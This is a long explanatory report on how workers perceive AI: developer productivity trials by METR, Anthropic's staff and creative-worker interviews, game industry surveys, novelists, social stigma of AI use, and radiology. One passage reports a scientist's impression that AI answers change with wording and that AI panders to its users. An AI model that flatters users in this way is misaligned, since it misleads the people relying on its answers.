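Developers can report AI's effects on their work only as accurately as they perceive them. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, tested this perception in 2025, and Becker, Rush and colleagues published the results as *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*.

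The researchers recruited 16 developers who had worked for an average of five years on large open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and improve. The developers listed 246 real tasks from those projects, such as fixing bugs and adding features. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, running Anthropic's Claude models of the time.

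Tasks took 19% longer with AI, though the developers had expected it to cut their time by 24% and still believed afterwards that it had cut it by 20%. The outside economists and machine-learning researchers METR asked were further off, predicting savings of nearly 40%.

The trial was small, and its developers knew their projects so well that they had little to learn from an assistant. Its results on AI's abilities are dated because it used tools from early 2025, but its findings about judgement have held up better. Experts who inspected AI output in their own field all day and discarded more than half of it still overrated its help. Their knowledge of their work did not make them too harsh on AI, but it also did not make them good at estimating how much time the tool took, perhaps because waiting for an answer and correcting it feels easier than writing from nothing. The 52% of developers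 who told Stack Overflow in 2025 that AI had improved their productivity may have made the same mistake.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February 2026 it reported that the returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the new recruits 4% less. Neither estimate was precise enough to rule out no effect. A more striking problem was that between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks from the trial because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI.

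Those were presumably the tasks where AI helped most, so the trial probably underestimated the gain, and METR decided to redesign it. METR concluded that AI probably sped developers up more than it had a year earlier. The refusals are also evidence of acceptance that no questionnaire provides, because these developers gave up paid work to avoid programming without AI.

### Anthropic's own engineers

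Programmers at the companies that build AI are among its most intensive users. *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (December 2025) draws on a survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers, 53 interviews, and records of how staff used its coding tool. On average, respondents said they used Claude, the company's AI model, in about 60% of their work and that it made them 50% more productive. They recalled figures of 28% and 20% from a year earlier. Most thought they could fully hand over no more than a fifth of their work, and they supervised the rest.

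Some of the same engineers could now work in areas where they had little training, but feared that their deeper knowledge would fade from lack of practice. Engineers who solve a hard problem by hand read documentation and code they don't need for it, and so learn how the system fits together. They lose that incidental learning when they hand the problem to Claude. Anthropic calls this a paradox of supervision, because using Claude well means checking its work, and checking takes the skills that constant use may erode.

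Some developers missed the pleasure of writing code, while others found that they had only ever cared about the result. Several said they now asked Claude the questions they used to ask colleagues, which saved the colleagues' time but left junior staff with less guidance. Many could not predict what their job would be in a few years. Some were optimistic about the near future but expected AI to eventually make them irrelevant.

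Anthropic sells the tool, which is a good reason to discount its productivity figures, especially as they are the kind of estimates that METR's developers got wrong. The employees' worries are more credible, since a company gains little by publicizing that its product may weaken its customers' skills. These employees also chose to work at an AI company and stand to profit if AI succeeds, so they are less likely than most people to object to AI on principle or fear for their income. Some still feared for their skills and future role, which suggests that a secure salary does not remove the other two losses, of standing and of meaning. A survey of one company's staff cannot show how common such feelings are elsewhere.

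### From writing code to checking it

Developers outside the AI companies report similar worries. In 2025, 20% of those who answered Stack Overflow's question about frustrations said they had become less confident in their ability to solve problems. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, reported that developers in its own survey that year mainly feared losing control, and that they cared about preserving their sense of professional competence.

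Melegati suggests why the change might hurt even developers who keep their jobs and like the tools. As AI generates more of the code, developers spend more of their day testing and inspecting it. Testing is already a separate occupation, and developers have long looked down on it. In a survey of 220 software professionals in India, Canada, Cuba and China, which Melegati cites, respondents described testers as second-class citizens who have no part in decisions and take the blame for poor quality. Another study found that developers considered testing mundane and preferred to do other things.

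A developer who checks AI output all day may feel demoted, even though her title and pay are the same. Craig and colleagues would call this a threat to both social identity and role identity. Testers could experience the same change as a promotion, because the skill their colleagues undervalued is now the scarce one. Software architects, who design the overall structure of a system, might barely notice. Research that Melegati reviews describes them as solitary decision-makers who dislike sharing what they know, and developers in Stack Overflow's surveys are slow to hand architectural decisions to AI.

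Seniority also makes a difference, as the interviews with 11 engineers showed. Melegati argues that people revise their professional identity most readily early in a career, which should help young developers adapt. But they do so largely by imitating role models, and nobody has yet spent twenty years supervising AI-written code, which should make adapting harder. In an earlier experiment by Melegati and colleagues, students described the developer as a user of tools, a builder, a seeker of information or a team player. AI gives users of tools a better tool, but it competes with builders for their work.

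Most of this is a research agenda based on thin evidence. The interviews come from a single company, and the studies of testers' low standing measured attitudes formed before AI wrote much code. The agenda leads to one testable prediction. If identity matters, developers who see themselves as builders should like AI less than equally skilled colleagues who see themselves as solvers of other people's problems, even when the tool speeds both up equally.

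## Game studios: the closer to the work, the lower the opinion

Surveys of software developers cover people who do roughly the same work. Game studios also employ artists, writers, marketers, accountants and managers, so researchers can compare people whose craft AI imitates with those whose routine tasks it speeds up. The Game Developers Conference (GDC), an annual trade event, surveys all of these groups.

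GDC's *2026 State of the Game Industry* (2026) is based on a survey of more than 2,300 people, who answered between 4 November and 5 December 2025, according to GamesBeat's *State of Game Industry survey sheds light on layoffs*. Among respondents, 36% used generative AI in their job, and 52% thought it was having a negative impact on the industry. Another 30% thought the impact was mixed, and 7% thought it was positive.

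### Opinion and use by job

GDC published no 2026 figures on AI use among artists, designers or programmers. The figures for those groups come from its 2024 survey, which it reported in *State of the Game Industry 2023*.

| Group | Use generative AI at work | View of its impact on the industry, January 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Visual and technical artists | 16% (2024) | 64% negative |
| Game designers and writers | 21% of designers, 13% of writers (2024) | 63% negative |
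| Programmers | 25% (2024) | 59% negative |
| Business staff | 58% | 19% positive (business operations and services) |
| Upper management | 47% | 19% positive (executives) |
| All respondents | 36% | 52% negative, 7% positive |

Use also fell with rank, from 47% in upper management to 36% among studio directors and 29% among the staff below them.

GDC did not report what share of business staff viewed AI negatively, but it was probably below about 40%. Artists, designers, writers and programmers made up 55% of respondents. For the overall figure to be 52%, about 40% of the other respondents must have viewed AI negatively. Those others included testers and community staff, who were strongly opposed and would have raised the average.

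The survey question was about AI's effect on the industry, not whether respondents liked AI, trusted its output or feared for their own jobs. A programmer can be glad of a coding assistant and still think AI is bad for games. This may partly explain why 59% of game programmers were negative while 62% of Stack Overflow's respondents were favourable to AI in their own work.

People in the industry mostly used AI for supporting tasks. Among AI users, 81% used it for research or brainstorming, 47% for emails and other daily tasks, and 47% for help with code. Only 19% used it to generate game assets such as art and sound, which is about 7% of everyone surveyed.

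Henseke found that people across Europe use AI most in the occupations where it can do most of the work. Artists don't fit this pattern. Image generators can produce concept art, the early sketches that set how a character or place will look, yet in 2024 business staff were almost three times as likely as visual artists to use generative AI.

### How far opinion has fallen

GDC has asked about AI's impact in each survey since 2024. The second row of this table comes from GDC (2025), and the last row comes from IT之家's *GDC调查：40%游戏产业从业者在使用AI，55%对其持批评态度* (2026).

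| Report | Use generative AI | Positive | Mixed | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 31% | 21% | 57% | 18% |
| 2025 | 36% | 13% | 51% | 30% |
| January 2026 | 36% | 7% | 30% | 52% |
| November 2026 | 40% | not available | not available | 55% |

GDC warns that changes to its 2026 survey make comparisons with earlier years difficult, and says it will have reliable ones only in 2027. It still prints 18%, 30% and 52% side by side and repeats the comparison in its online summary. For 2026, it moved to a new survey platform, gave people different questions depending on their job, and tried to reach more marketers, executives and investors. In 2024 it had also asked what impact AI will have, while in later years it asked what impact AI is having. Someone could have predicted a mixed impact in 2024 and called the impact so far negative a year later without changing their mind about the eventual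 impact.

Even so, opinion of AI probably did worsen. Business staff and executives think better of AI than the people who make games, so including more of them should have reduced the negative share. The change also cannot come from sceptics starting to use AI later, as it might in a survey of users alone, because GDC asked both users and non-users.

The rise from 52% to 55% during 2026 could be chance. GDC states a margin of error of three points for the January figures, but that assumes a random sample, and its respondents chose to take part. The November survey also drew on a broader group, more than 2,600 people from 69 countries, as Takahashi (2026) reports in *GDC survey captures changing game professional views of AI adoption*.

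In 2024, programmers were among the groups more likely to expect AI to have a positive impact, along with business and marketing staff. By the end of 2025, nearly six in ten programmers were negative about it, and their opinion was much closer to that of artists. Coding assistants improved greatly in between, so the change could fit the idea that opinion worsens when AI reaches one's own craft. It could also fit a general loss of confidence in an industry that was cutting jobs.

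### Training on artists' work

More than 1,600 people told GDC what considerations or values guided their decisions about using AI. GDC sorted their answers with an internal AI tool, so the results depend on how accurately the tool classified them. About 30% of the answers opposed using AI in any capacity. The biggest objections concerned where the training data came from, how much energy AI consumes, and the risk that it will replace jobs.

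The objection about data is that image generators learn from vast numbers of pictures with descriptions, many of which companies took from the web without asking the artists. The generators can then produce pictures in a similar style for customers who might otherwise have hired those artists. One respondent to the 2024 survey complained that toolmakers make it difficult or impossible to remove one's work, and that the families of dead artists must carry on the fight for them.

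*Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (2025) discusses these grievances in terms of consent, credit and compensation. It also describes a technical defence, Glaze, which Shan and colleagues built for artists to apply to work they share online. A model trained on the treated pictures fails to learn the artist's style.

Compensation concerns income and credit concerns standing, but someone can care about consent even if she loses nothing. An image generator trained only on pictures whose makers had agreed and been paid would help to separate these concerns. It should satisfy an artist who cares about consent, but it would compete just as hard for an illustrator's commissions. The owner of a Norwegian studio told GDC that an ethically sourced tool might one day be of interest, but had no use for tools that create assets because the team enjoyed making the game.

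Chatbots learned from other people's writing in much the same way, so an artist who objects on principle to training without consent should object to them too. In *ORIBA* (2025), a study of artists who invent original characters, participants gave AI dialogue systems an average score of 4.07 and image generators 3.07, and they disagreed much more about the image generators. One artist was neutral about language models but said she would not change her negative view of AI pictures until questions of authorship were resolved. This resembles the observation about early adopters, because the same people judged AI inside and outside their own craft. But the study was not of game studios, and part of the difference may be that the artists found chatbots more useful.

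Some of GDC's respondents draw a similar line. A solo developer in Washington State who works in art uses AI because it is hard to compete without it, but refuses to put any of its output into a game. A marketing manager in Canada speaks out against AI but uses ChatGPT to test marketing ideas, and admits this is hypocritical.

Data centres use electricity whatever the user's profession, so the objection to AI's energy use applies equally to artists and business staff. It can explain why some people reject AI altogether, but it accounts for the gap between the two groups only if artists care more about the environment.

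### Quality and pressure to use AI

Doubts about quality are less prominent among game workers than among software developers, whose main frustration was code that was almost right. Quality ranked below intellectual property theft and energy in GDC's 2025 list of concerns, and it was not among the three main objections in January 2026. The wording may have contributed, since a question about values invites moral answers.

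Doubts about quality remain, however. Respondents to the November survey complained of poor AI-made games on the online shop Steam (林, 2026, *GDC 調查：四成遊戲開發者已導入生成式 AI*). For *It creates lesser games*, GamesRadar+ interviewed 25 independent developers who avoid generative AI, although small teams with little money might seem to have the most to gain from it. GamesRadar+ sought out developers who avoid AI, so the interviews are weak evidence of how common their views are. *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games* (2026) summarises research in which some independent developers saw a "new golden era" of accessible game making and others saw low-quality assets.

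*Generative AI in Game Development* (2025) describes an event at which participants made games quickly with ChatGPT. They valued how fast it produced ideas, but some felt that the games were less their own. PC Format's *40% twórców gier korzysta z generatywnej AI* (2026) adds the loss of skills to the harms that game workers named in November.

Some people use AI because their employer leaves them little choice. The share whose company requires it rose from 2% in 2024 to 4% in 2025 and 6% in January 2026. An artist in Ukraine told GDC, "AI is theft. I have to use it, otherwise I'm gonna get fired." In November, 27% of workers at the largest studios felt encouraged or pressured to use AI, compared with 9% at independent studios, according to 林.

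Fear of colleagues' disapproval can also lead people to hide their AI use. One game designer in California told GDC that they kept all their AI use secret "for fear of backlash". The remote workers in Almog's study had similar worries about their image. Reported use could therefore be too low in a profession where AI is this unpopular.

### Layoffs and the reasons employers gave

Workers have an obvious reason to fear for their jobs. In the January 2026 report, 17% of respondents had lost a job in the previous 12 months and another 11% in the 12 months before that. Of these people, 48% had not found another job. Job loss in the past year was most common among game designers and writers (20%) and least common in business operations and services (8%).

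Employers rarely named AI as the cause of layoffs. GDC asked people who had experienced layoffs for up to three reasons their company had given. Restructuring was the most common, at 43%, followed by budget cuts and market conditions at 38% each, while automation or AI was at 6%. A company might well describe a plan to replace artists with software as restructuring, so AI's true share could be higher. But the workers mostly blamed mismanagement, greed and the economy, and saw AI as one cause among several. Edge's *I'd rather quit the industry than use generative AI* reports that Electronic Arts cut staff across its Battlefield studios during the 2026 conference, even though the latest Battlefield had sold more than seven million copies in three days.

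Business operations had lost the fewest people and was among the most positive about AI, so layoffs and opinion go together across jobs. But GDC found in 2025 that individuals who had lost a job in the past year were no more likely than others to have concerns about generative AI. This is only weak evidence against fear for income as the main explanation. Concern was already so common that there was little room for a difference, with 84% at least somewhat worried about the ethics of AI in 2024, and people who have kept their jobs can also be afraid of losing them.

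In January 2026, 57% of the students surveyed thought AI was having a negative impact, while 53% of educators called the impact mixed. The students had not yet found work in the industry, and 74% were worried about their prospects. But only about 50 students were surveyed, and a larger share of the educators used AI.

### Do managers just see more of the benefit?

GDC found that the groups of game workers who used generative AI most had the best opinion of it. It introduces its findings by suggesting that game workers like AI less the more they know about it, but it did not measure their knowledge. A more natural reading is that managers like AI because it drafts their emails and summarises their research fairly well.

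This is probably true, but a difference in benefit does not rule out fear for income as an explanation, and the two may be linked. Suppose an art director needs twenty sketches of a castle. A generator produces them in an hour, so she no longer has to wait a week for a concept artist. Both are right about the tool, but they disagree about its impact because she saves time and he loses the commission.

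*AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development* (2026) concludes from the GDC data that AI has entered the organisation of game development faster than the craft and "is most resented exactly where it has penetrated least". But the resentment may be causing the low use. An artist who thinks image generators are theft will not use one unless she has to, and her studio may hesitate to ask her.

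Seniority also overlaps with other differences among game workers. Older workers are more likely to hold business roles, and older workers and men use AI more. GDC reports these comparisons separately, so it is unclear how much of the gap between managers and staff comes from rank itself.

Even among executives, only 19% thought AI was having a positive impact. VGC's *Report finds that 94% of studios use AI* (2026) covers 101 confidential interviews with senior studio leaders, more than half of whom said AI was not deeply embedded in production.

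### Bargaining over AI

Game workers' unions have begun to negotiate over AI, and their demands go beyond pay. IWGB Game Workers' *On Generative AI Usage in the Games Industry*, a manifesto that a British union branch wrote with Irish, Spanish and Italian groups, warns of fewer jobs, especially for juniors, of workers being forced to use AI, and of lost pride in their work. It describes workers moving from using their skills to supervising a machine and fixing its mistakes, much as Melegati does for programmers. It deliberately leaves out the quality of AI output, so most of its argument would still apply if that output were excellent. It is a campaign document meant to reduce the harms of generative AI and ideally to eliminate them.

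In September 2026, nearly 1,900 workers represented by the Communications Workers of America at Blizzard, the Microsoft-owned studio behind *World of Warcraft*, ratified contracts after two years of bargaining. The contracts require Blizzard to discuss, evaluate and bargain over its use of AI, but do not prohibit it. According to PC Gamer's *Blizzard must now 'discuss, evaluate, and bargain' its AI usage*, the requirement applies whenever the company wants to introduce generative AI.

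The other main gains concern layoffs. Microsoft had cut 1,600 jobs earlier in the year and planned to cut 1,600 more, according to *After Years Of Company Stalling, Blizzard Workers Win Mega-Contract* (Grayson, 2026). For 14 months after a layoff, workers now have the right to return to open positions in Blizzard's unionised teams. They also receive four extra weeks of severance pay. In 1974, New York's printers obtained lifetime job security in exchange for full automation. Blizzard's workers have far less security, but they have kept the right to argue about automation.

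## Writers, artists and scientists: worry against distrust

Surveys of game studios found that artists had a lower opinion of AI than managers did, but the surveys did not cover whether artists distrusted its output or feared for their livelihoods. Anthropic (2025) interviewed creative workers and scientists about both subjects. Neither group had much trust in AI, but only the creative workers were very worried about it.

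### How Anthropic ran the interviews

Anthropic had Claude interview 1,250 professionals: 1,000 from any occupation, 125 creative workers and 125 scientists. Nearly half of the creative workers were writers and about a fifth were visual artists. The scientists came from more than 50 disciplines. Physicists and chemists were the largest groups, at 9% each.

Researchers gave Claude their goals and some hypotheses about each group, and Claude drafted questions for them to edit. It then held a typed conversation of 10 to 15 minutes with each person, adapting its questions to the answers. Another AI tool counted how many people raised each theme. Many of the percentages therefore show how many people mentioned a worry, and those who didn't mention it may still have had it.

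Anthropic recruited all the participants through crowdwork sites, where people do small paid tasks online, although each had another main job. They may be more comfortable with new software than their colleagues. They also knew that an AI was interviewing them about AI, which may have made them more polite about it or more open about using it. Afterwards, 97.6% rated the interview at least 5 out of 7, which suggests the sample was easy to please. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in good opinions of AI.

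Anthropic also interviewed the two specialist groups with different goals. It wanted to learn about scientists' trust in AI and the barriers to using it, and about AI's impact on creative workers' jobs and their hopes for the future. This may partly explain why scientists talked about reliability and creative workers about the fate of their trade.

### Satisfied but worried, distrustful but calm

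Of the creative workers, 97% said AI saved them time and 68% said it improved the quality of their work. One web writer went from 2,000 polished words a day to more than 5,000. According to The Decoder's *70% of creative professionals fear stigma over AI use, Anthropic study finds*, creative workers scored about 60 for satisfaction on Anthropic's chart of emotions but about 20 each for trust and pride. Game developers and visual artists combined high satisfaction with high worry, while designers were mostly frustrated.

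Their worries were mainly about income. A voice actor said that some kinds of voice work, such as industrial recordings, had "essentially died". A composer feared that music platforms would use their own libraries to generate endless new tracks. One artist expected to have to sell AI-generated work to keep up.

All 125 participants wanted to stay in control of what they made, but many admitted that AI sometimes made the creative decisions. One artist put the split at 60% AI and 40% their own ideas. A person can lose control over creative decisions while earning more than before.

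Scientists used AI for reading the literature, writing and coding, but mostly not for forming hypotheses or running experiments. Concerns about trust and reliability were the main barrier in 79% of the interviews with them. A mathematician found that checking the output took about as much time as the AI was meant to save. A chemical engineer noticed that the answers changed with the wording of the question and concluded that AI panders to its users.

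The scientists were not hostile to AI, since 91% wanted more help from it. Most wanted that help throughout their research, and many hoped for a system that could produce new scientific ideas. People who objected to AI because it would make their work less meaningful would least want it in such a central role. But it is easy to want a system that does not exist yet, before learning how it would affect one's own position.

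Few scientists feared for their jobs. A microbiologist had worked with a bacterial strain that needed attention when its cells reached certain colours, which people learn to recognise by eye and seldom write down. A mechanical engineer said that AI designed good experiments, but that limits on money, time and specimens often ruled them out.

### Why the two come apart

Professionals who distrust AI can still lose work to it if their clients are satisfied with the result. A publisher may not notice that a chatbot's translation missed a joke. A photographer may lose a commission because a company that wants a picture of a shoe doesn't notice or care that the shadow in an AI picture falls the wrong way.

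A chemist's result has to be true because other people will build on it. If checking an AI's answer takes as long as finding one without it, the chemist's employer gains little from the AI. The faults that scientists complained about therefore also protected their jobs, whereas in the creative trades distrust and worry could rise together.

Pay is another likely reason. Many artists and writers sell their work piece by piece, while many scientists earn a salary. In December 2025 Claude interviewed 80,508 of its users for Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, which reports that 23% of freelance creative workers had gained economically from AI and 17% had felt less secure because of it. Both shares were low among academics.

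Worry about displacement was fairly even across job categories, which is some evidence against a special fear among creative workers. But that measure seems to include worry about other people's jobs as well as one's own. Another analysis by Anthropic counted only people who said AI was already replacing their role or soon would. The quarter of respondents in the most exposed occupations said so three times as often as the least exposed quarter. The difference between the two results looks like the general-personal gap again.

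Unreliability was the most common concern among the 80,508 Claude users, at 27%, ahead of jobs and the economy at 22%. Yet concern about jobs and the economy better predicted overall opinion of AI. Nearly half of the lawyers had encountered unreliable output themselves, but lawyers also reported the most benefit from AI in making decisions. People seem to tolerate a tool that makes mistakes more easily than one that threatens their income, although these users had all found some reason to keep using Claude.

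The scientists' view that AI could not do the core of research is out of date in at least one field, mathematics. During 2026 AI systems solved major open problems there, and software that checks every step of a proof removed much of the work that Anthropic's mathematician had complained about. If scientists were calm only because AI was unreliable, their distrust should now be falling and their worry rising, first in fields where a computer can check the answer. Scientists who rely on a laboratory, a salary or a trained eye have more reason to stay calm. Anthropic interviewed each person only once, in 2025, so its data cannot show whether distrust has fallen or worry has risen.

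### A tool in someone else's trade

A creative director in Anthropic's study contrasted liking AI with being threatened by it: "I fully understand that my gain is another creative's loss." The director used to pay a product photographer $2,000 a day but no longer does.

If the photographer used to work ten days a year for this client, the director saves $20,000 by using AI and the photographer loses the same amount. Like the art director and the concept artist, the two could agree on every fault in a generated picture and still have opposite opinions of the tool.

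The director decides what a campaign should look like, and in this example AI has not taken over that job. If clients began asking a chatbot for the whole campaign, the director would be in the photographer's position. The director also knew about the harm, so people can like AI in someone else's trade while knowing what it does there.

A photographer in the same study was pleased with AI because it had cut the editing time for a job from 12 weeks to about 3. Some photographers pay retouchers to do that editing. The order in which AI reaches different tasks may determine who is enthusiastic about it at any given time, though two remarks that Anthropic chose to publish can only illustrate this.

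### Collaborating or delegating

When Claude asked people how they used AI, 65% described its main role as augmentation and 35% as automation. In Anthropic's records of actual Claude use, the split was nearly even, at 47% augmentation and 49% automation.

Anthropic offers several explanations. The two groups may have included different kinds of people, or may have used other companies' AI for other tasks. Users may rework Claude's output after the chat ends, which would make a conversation look more like delegation than it was. People may also describe their use inaccurately, or see it as more collaborative than it is.

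A simpler possibility is that the figures differ because the 65% is a share of people and the 47% a share of tasks. Suppose 65 of 100 people mostly collaborate with AI, 35 mostly delegate to it, and each person who delegates gives it twice as many tasks as each person who collaborates. There would be 70 delegated tasks for every 65 collaborative ones, so collaboration would make up 48% of the total even though everyone had described their own use correctly. People who delegate could plausibly hand over more tasks, since delegating a task takes less time than working through it with a chatbot.

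Another part of the explanation is probably that people describe themselves flatteringly. Creative workers who wanted control found on reflection that they had given some of it away. One musician said "I hate to admit it" before conceding that the software had most of the control. Saying that they collaborate with AI protects people's sense of doing their job well, which Craig and colleagues call role identity. Of the people interviewed, 48% had considered moving towards work overseeing AI systems.

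### Novelists, illustrators and translators

Almost everyone in Anthropic's creative group used AI, so the interviews cannot represent writers who avoid it. The University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* reports a survey of 258 published novelists and 74 agents, editors and other publishing professionals, conducted between February and May 2025. Only a third of the novelists used AI in their writing.

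Just over half (51%) thought AI was likely to replace their work entirely, 39% said it had already reduced their income, and 85% expected it to reduce their future income. Yet 80% of everyone surveyed agreed that AI benefits parts of society.

Novelists objected more strongly the closer AI came to the writing itself. Thirty percent were "extremely negative" about using it to find facts, 43% about using it to edit, 87% about using it to write short passages and 97% about using it to write whole novels. About 20% used AI to find facts and 8% to edit their own text.

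This order is what one would expect of people who object because of what a novel is for. Some described the "friction" and "pain" of a first draft as necessary to a good book, and many believed that fiction exists to explore human complexity. But fear for income would produce the same order, because an AI that writes whole novels competes with novelists and one that looks up the price of bread in 1840 does not. Editing is a better test of the two explanations, because a novelist who edits her own book with AI loses no sales by it and may save money. Yet 43% were extremely negative about using AI this way, and many said that editing is deeply creative work.

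Novelists can think little of AI fiction and still expect it to replace them. The novelist Tracy Chevalier compared human-written novels to hand-knitted jumpers, which most people admire but do not buy because machine-made ones cost less. Respondents considered romance the most vulnerable genre, and 66% called its authors "extremely threatened".

Some of the damage to novelists' incomes came through other work. The median British author earned £7,000 from writing in 2022, and many also depend on copywriting or translation. Clementine Collett, who ran the survey, says AI is rapidly drying up these sources of income.

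The Society of Authors, a British trade union for writers, illustrators and translators, surveyed its members and other authors in January 2024. The European Writers' Council's *SoA Survey UK* (2024) gives figures for four groups.

| Group | Had used generative AI at work | Had lost work to it | Said it had reduced their income | Expected it to harm future income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translators | 37% | 36% | 43% | 77% |
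| Illustrators | 12% | 26% | 37% | 78% |
| Non-fiction writers | 25% | not available | not available | 57% |
| Fiction writers | 20% | not available | not available | 65% |

Translators used AI about three times as often as illustrators, but both groups were equally pessimistic about their future income. Avoiding AI did not protect illustrators, because their clients could use it without them. Of the translators, 8% had used AI because a publisher or other client asked them to, like the translator whose publisher wants her to correct a chatbot's draft. Nearly 30% had used it for other reasons.

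The Society has 12,500 members and received 787 responses, so at most about 6% of members answered. People who had lost work had more reason to respond, so the true share of translators who had lost work by then was probably below 36%.

Later figures need the same caution. Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Creative Industries Call for an AI Regulatory Framework* covers a January 2026 report in which 86% of authors said AI had reduced their earnings, more than twice the share of novelists who said so in the Cambridge survey. Losses may have grown since then, but trade associations published the report to argue for regulation, and its respondents may have been unusually badly affected. Its percentages for translators and illustrators are identical to those from 2024, so they appear to be the old results.

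### The cost of admitting AI use

In Anthropic's interviews, 70% of creative workers mentioned having to manage how colleagues judged their AI use. A map artist did not want their brand tied to the stigma around AI. But 69% of the general workforce mentioned stigma too, so stigma cannot explain why creative workers are so worried.

Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, tested whether people are right to expect this judgment. In four experiments with 4,439 participants, they found that people who use AI at work both expect and receive lower ratings of their competence and motivation. Dolan (2025), in *People who use AI may pay a social price*, describes the experiments in detail.

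In the first study, 497 people imagined doing a task with either generative AI or an ordinary software dashboard. Those who imagined using AI expected managers and colleagues to think them lazier, less competent and easier to replace, and were less willing to tell anyone they had used it. In the second, 1,215 people read descriptions of employees who had help from AI, help from a person or no help. They rated the AI users as the laziest and least competent, whatever the employee's age, gender or occupation.

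In the third experiment, 1,718 people chose between job candidates and were paid according to how well their choice performed. Those who did not use AI tended to prefer candidates who didn't either, while frequent users tended to prefer daily users. In the fourth, people who didn't use AI rated AI users as a poorer fit for jobs such as writing notes by hand. The penalty disappeared when the job was clearly suited to AI, such as sending personalised emails.

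The participants were judging strangers from a short description, and a colleague's long record might count for more. But the results were similar when Almog later asked some of the remote workers who had sorted images with AI recommendations to evaluate each other. They marked a person down slightly more for accepting three extra AI recommendations than for one wrong answer, even though their pay depended only on picking accurate workers.

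The penalty also applies when the work is identical. Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, showed reviewers the same computer code with different accounts of how an engineer had written it. Reviewers who believed the engineer had used AI rated the engineer's competence 9% lower, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers.

Creative workers probably have more to lose from such judgments than most people, because their clients often pay partly for the effort and personality behind the work. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* reports that people attract far more criticism for using AI on personal tasks, where using it suggests they care less, than for using it to write code or arrange schedules. Readers may well judge a novelist who uses AI in the same way. Some novelists in the Cambridge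 survey worried that mere suspicion of AI use could damage their reputation.

The University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* describes 13 experiments in which people who disclosed relying on AI seemed less trustworthy. The more than 5,000 participants included legal analysts and hiring managers.

### What hidden use does to surveys

People outside the games industry also hide their use of AI. A fact-checker told Claude that when a colleague said they hated AI, "I just said nothing." Workers interviewed for *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026) worried about telling people who might judge them that they used AI, even when they could see that its use was common around them. Keeping quiet also stops them from teaching each other what the tools do badly.

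*Underreporting of AI use* surveyed 338 university students. About 60% said they used AI, but they estimated that about 90% of their peers did. In a second survey, students attributed the difference to shame and fear of seeming incompetent. But the broadcaster KQED points out that students may also overestimate how much their peers use AI, so the true figure could lie anywhere between the two.

In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) compared what people admit with what they do. They surveyed 2,500 people on Prolific, a website where researchers recruit study participants, and 11% of those asked directly said they had used AI to help complete a study. Others took part in a list experiment, which lets people admit something without identifying themselves.

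In a list experiment, some participants see three harmless statements and report only how many are true of them. Others see the same three plus a sensitive one, here that they had used AI on a study. If the groups averaged 1.20 and 1.34, about 14% of people would have counted the sensitive statement. The actual estimate was also about 14%. The difference from the 11% who admitted it without this anonymity could easily be due to chance, so anonymity did little to increase admissions.

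The researchers also examined the ChatGPT histories of 408 other Prolific workers who used it at least weekly, and 68% had used it on a study. About 63% of the people surveyed were also weekly users. If they behaved like the 408, at least 43% of everyone surveyed had used AI on a study, three or four times the share who said they had.

Shame may not be the only reason. The 408 workers had completed 712,930 studies, about 1,700 each, and AI had helped with 1% of them. Someone who asked ChatGPT one question two years ago may have forgotten it, or may not think of it as help. The list experiment supports this explanation, because people who were merely ashamed should have been more willing to admit using AI anonymously.

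The Cambridge researchers also promised anonymity, but their figure of 33% for novelists who use AI may still be too low. Collett (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on the Novel*, says that 67% never use it, partly because of how people view AI in creative work. The same disapproval could keep other novelists from mentioning that they use it.

Hidden use can also distort survey results about opinions. Suppose that 33 of 100 novelists admit to using AI and 10 more use it secretly. If those 10 also give the disapproving answers they think their colleagues expect, the survey will make novelists look more hostile to AI than they are. Employees at a company that rewards AI use may instead exaggerate both their use and their enthusiasm.

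Reports of lost work are likely to be too high, because losing a commission to AI is less embarrassing than using it, and the people who lost the most work are the most likely to respond. A survey of illustrators or translators may therefore underestimate how many use AI and overestimate how many it has harmed.

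## Doctors and radiologists: a predicted replacement that did not come

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who helped develop the methods behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. He thought it was obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or ten at most. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that the two AI researchers on stage with Hinton did not object.

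Ten years later, the United States is short of radiologists. Their number has grown by about 10% since the prediction, according to *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Their average pay rose 9% in 2025, to $571,000. In May 2026 a recruiting site counted 7,469 open jobs, 1,470 of them open for more than 60 days. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* cites an official projection that employment in radiology will grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations.

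Hinton's forecast about AI held up better than his career advice. An algorithm published in 2019 read chest X-rays more accurately than most of the radiologists in an experiment described below. But radiologists also consult other doctors, monitor patients and, in some cases, perform procedures. The number of scans has grown too, partly because AI tools made imaging cheaper and faster, and caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. In 2025 Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had focused too narrowly on images and expected change too soon, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*. He still thought he was right about the direction, with AI making radiologists more efficient and accurate.

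The advice may have made the shortage worse. A doctor in training wrote in The New Republic that at least a few acquaintances had chosen other careers because of such predictions. *Modern artificial intelligence and large language models in graduate medical education*, a 2025 review, describes a survey in which AI had deterred 17% of respondents from radiology.

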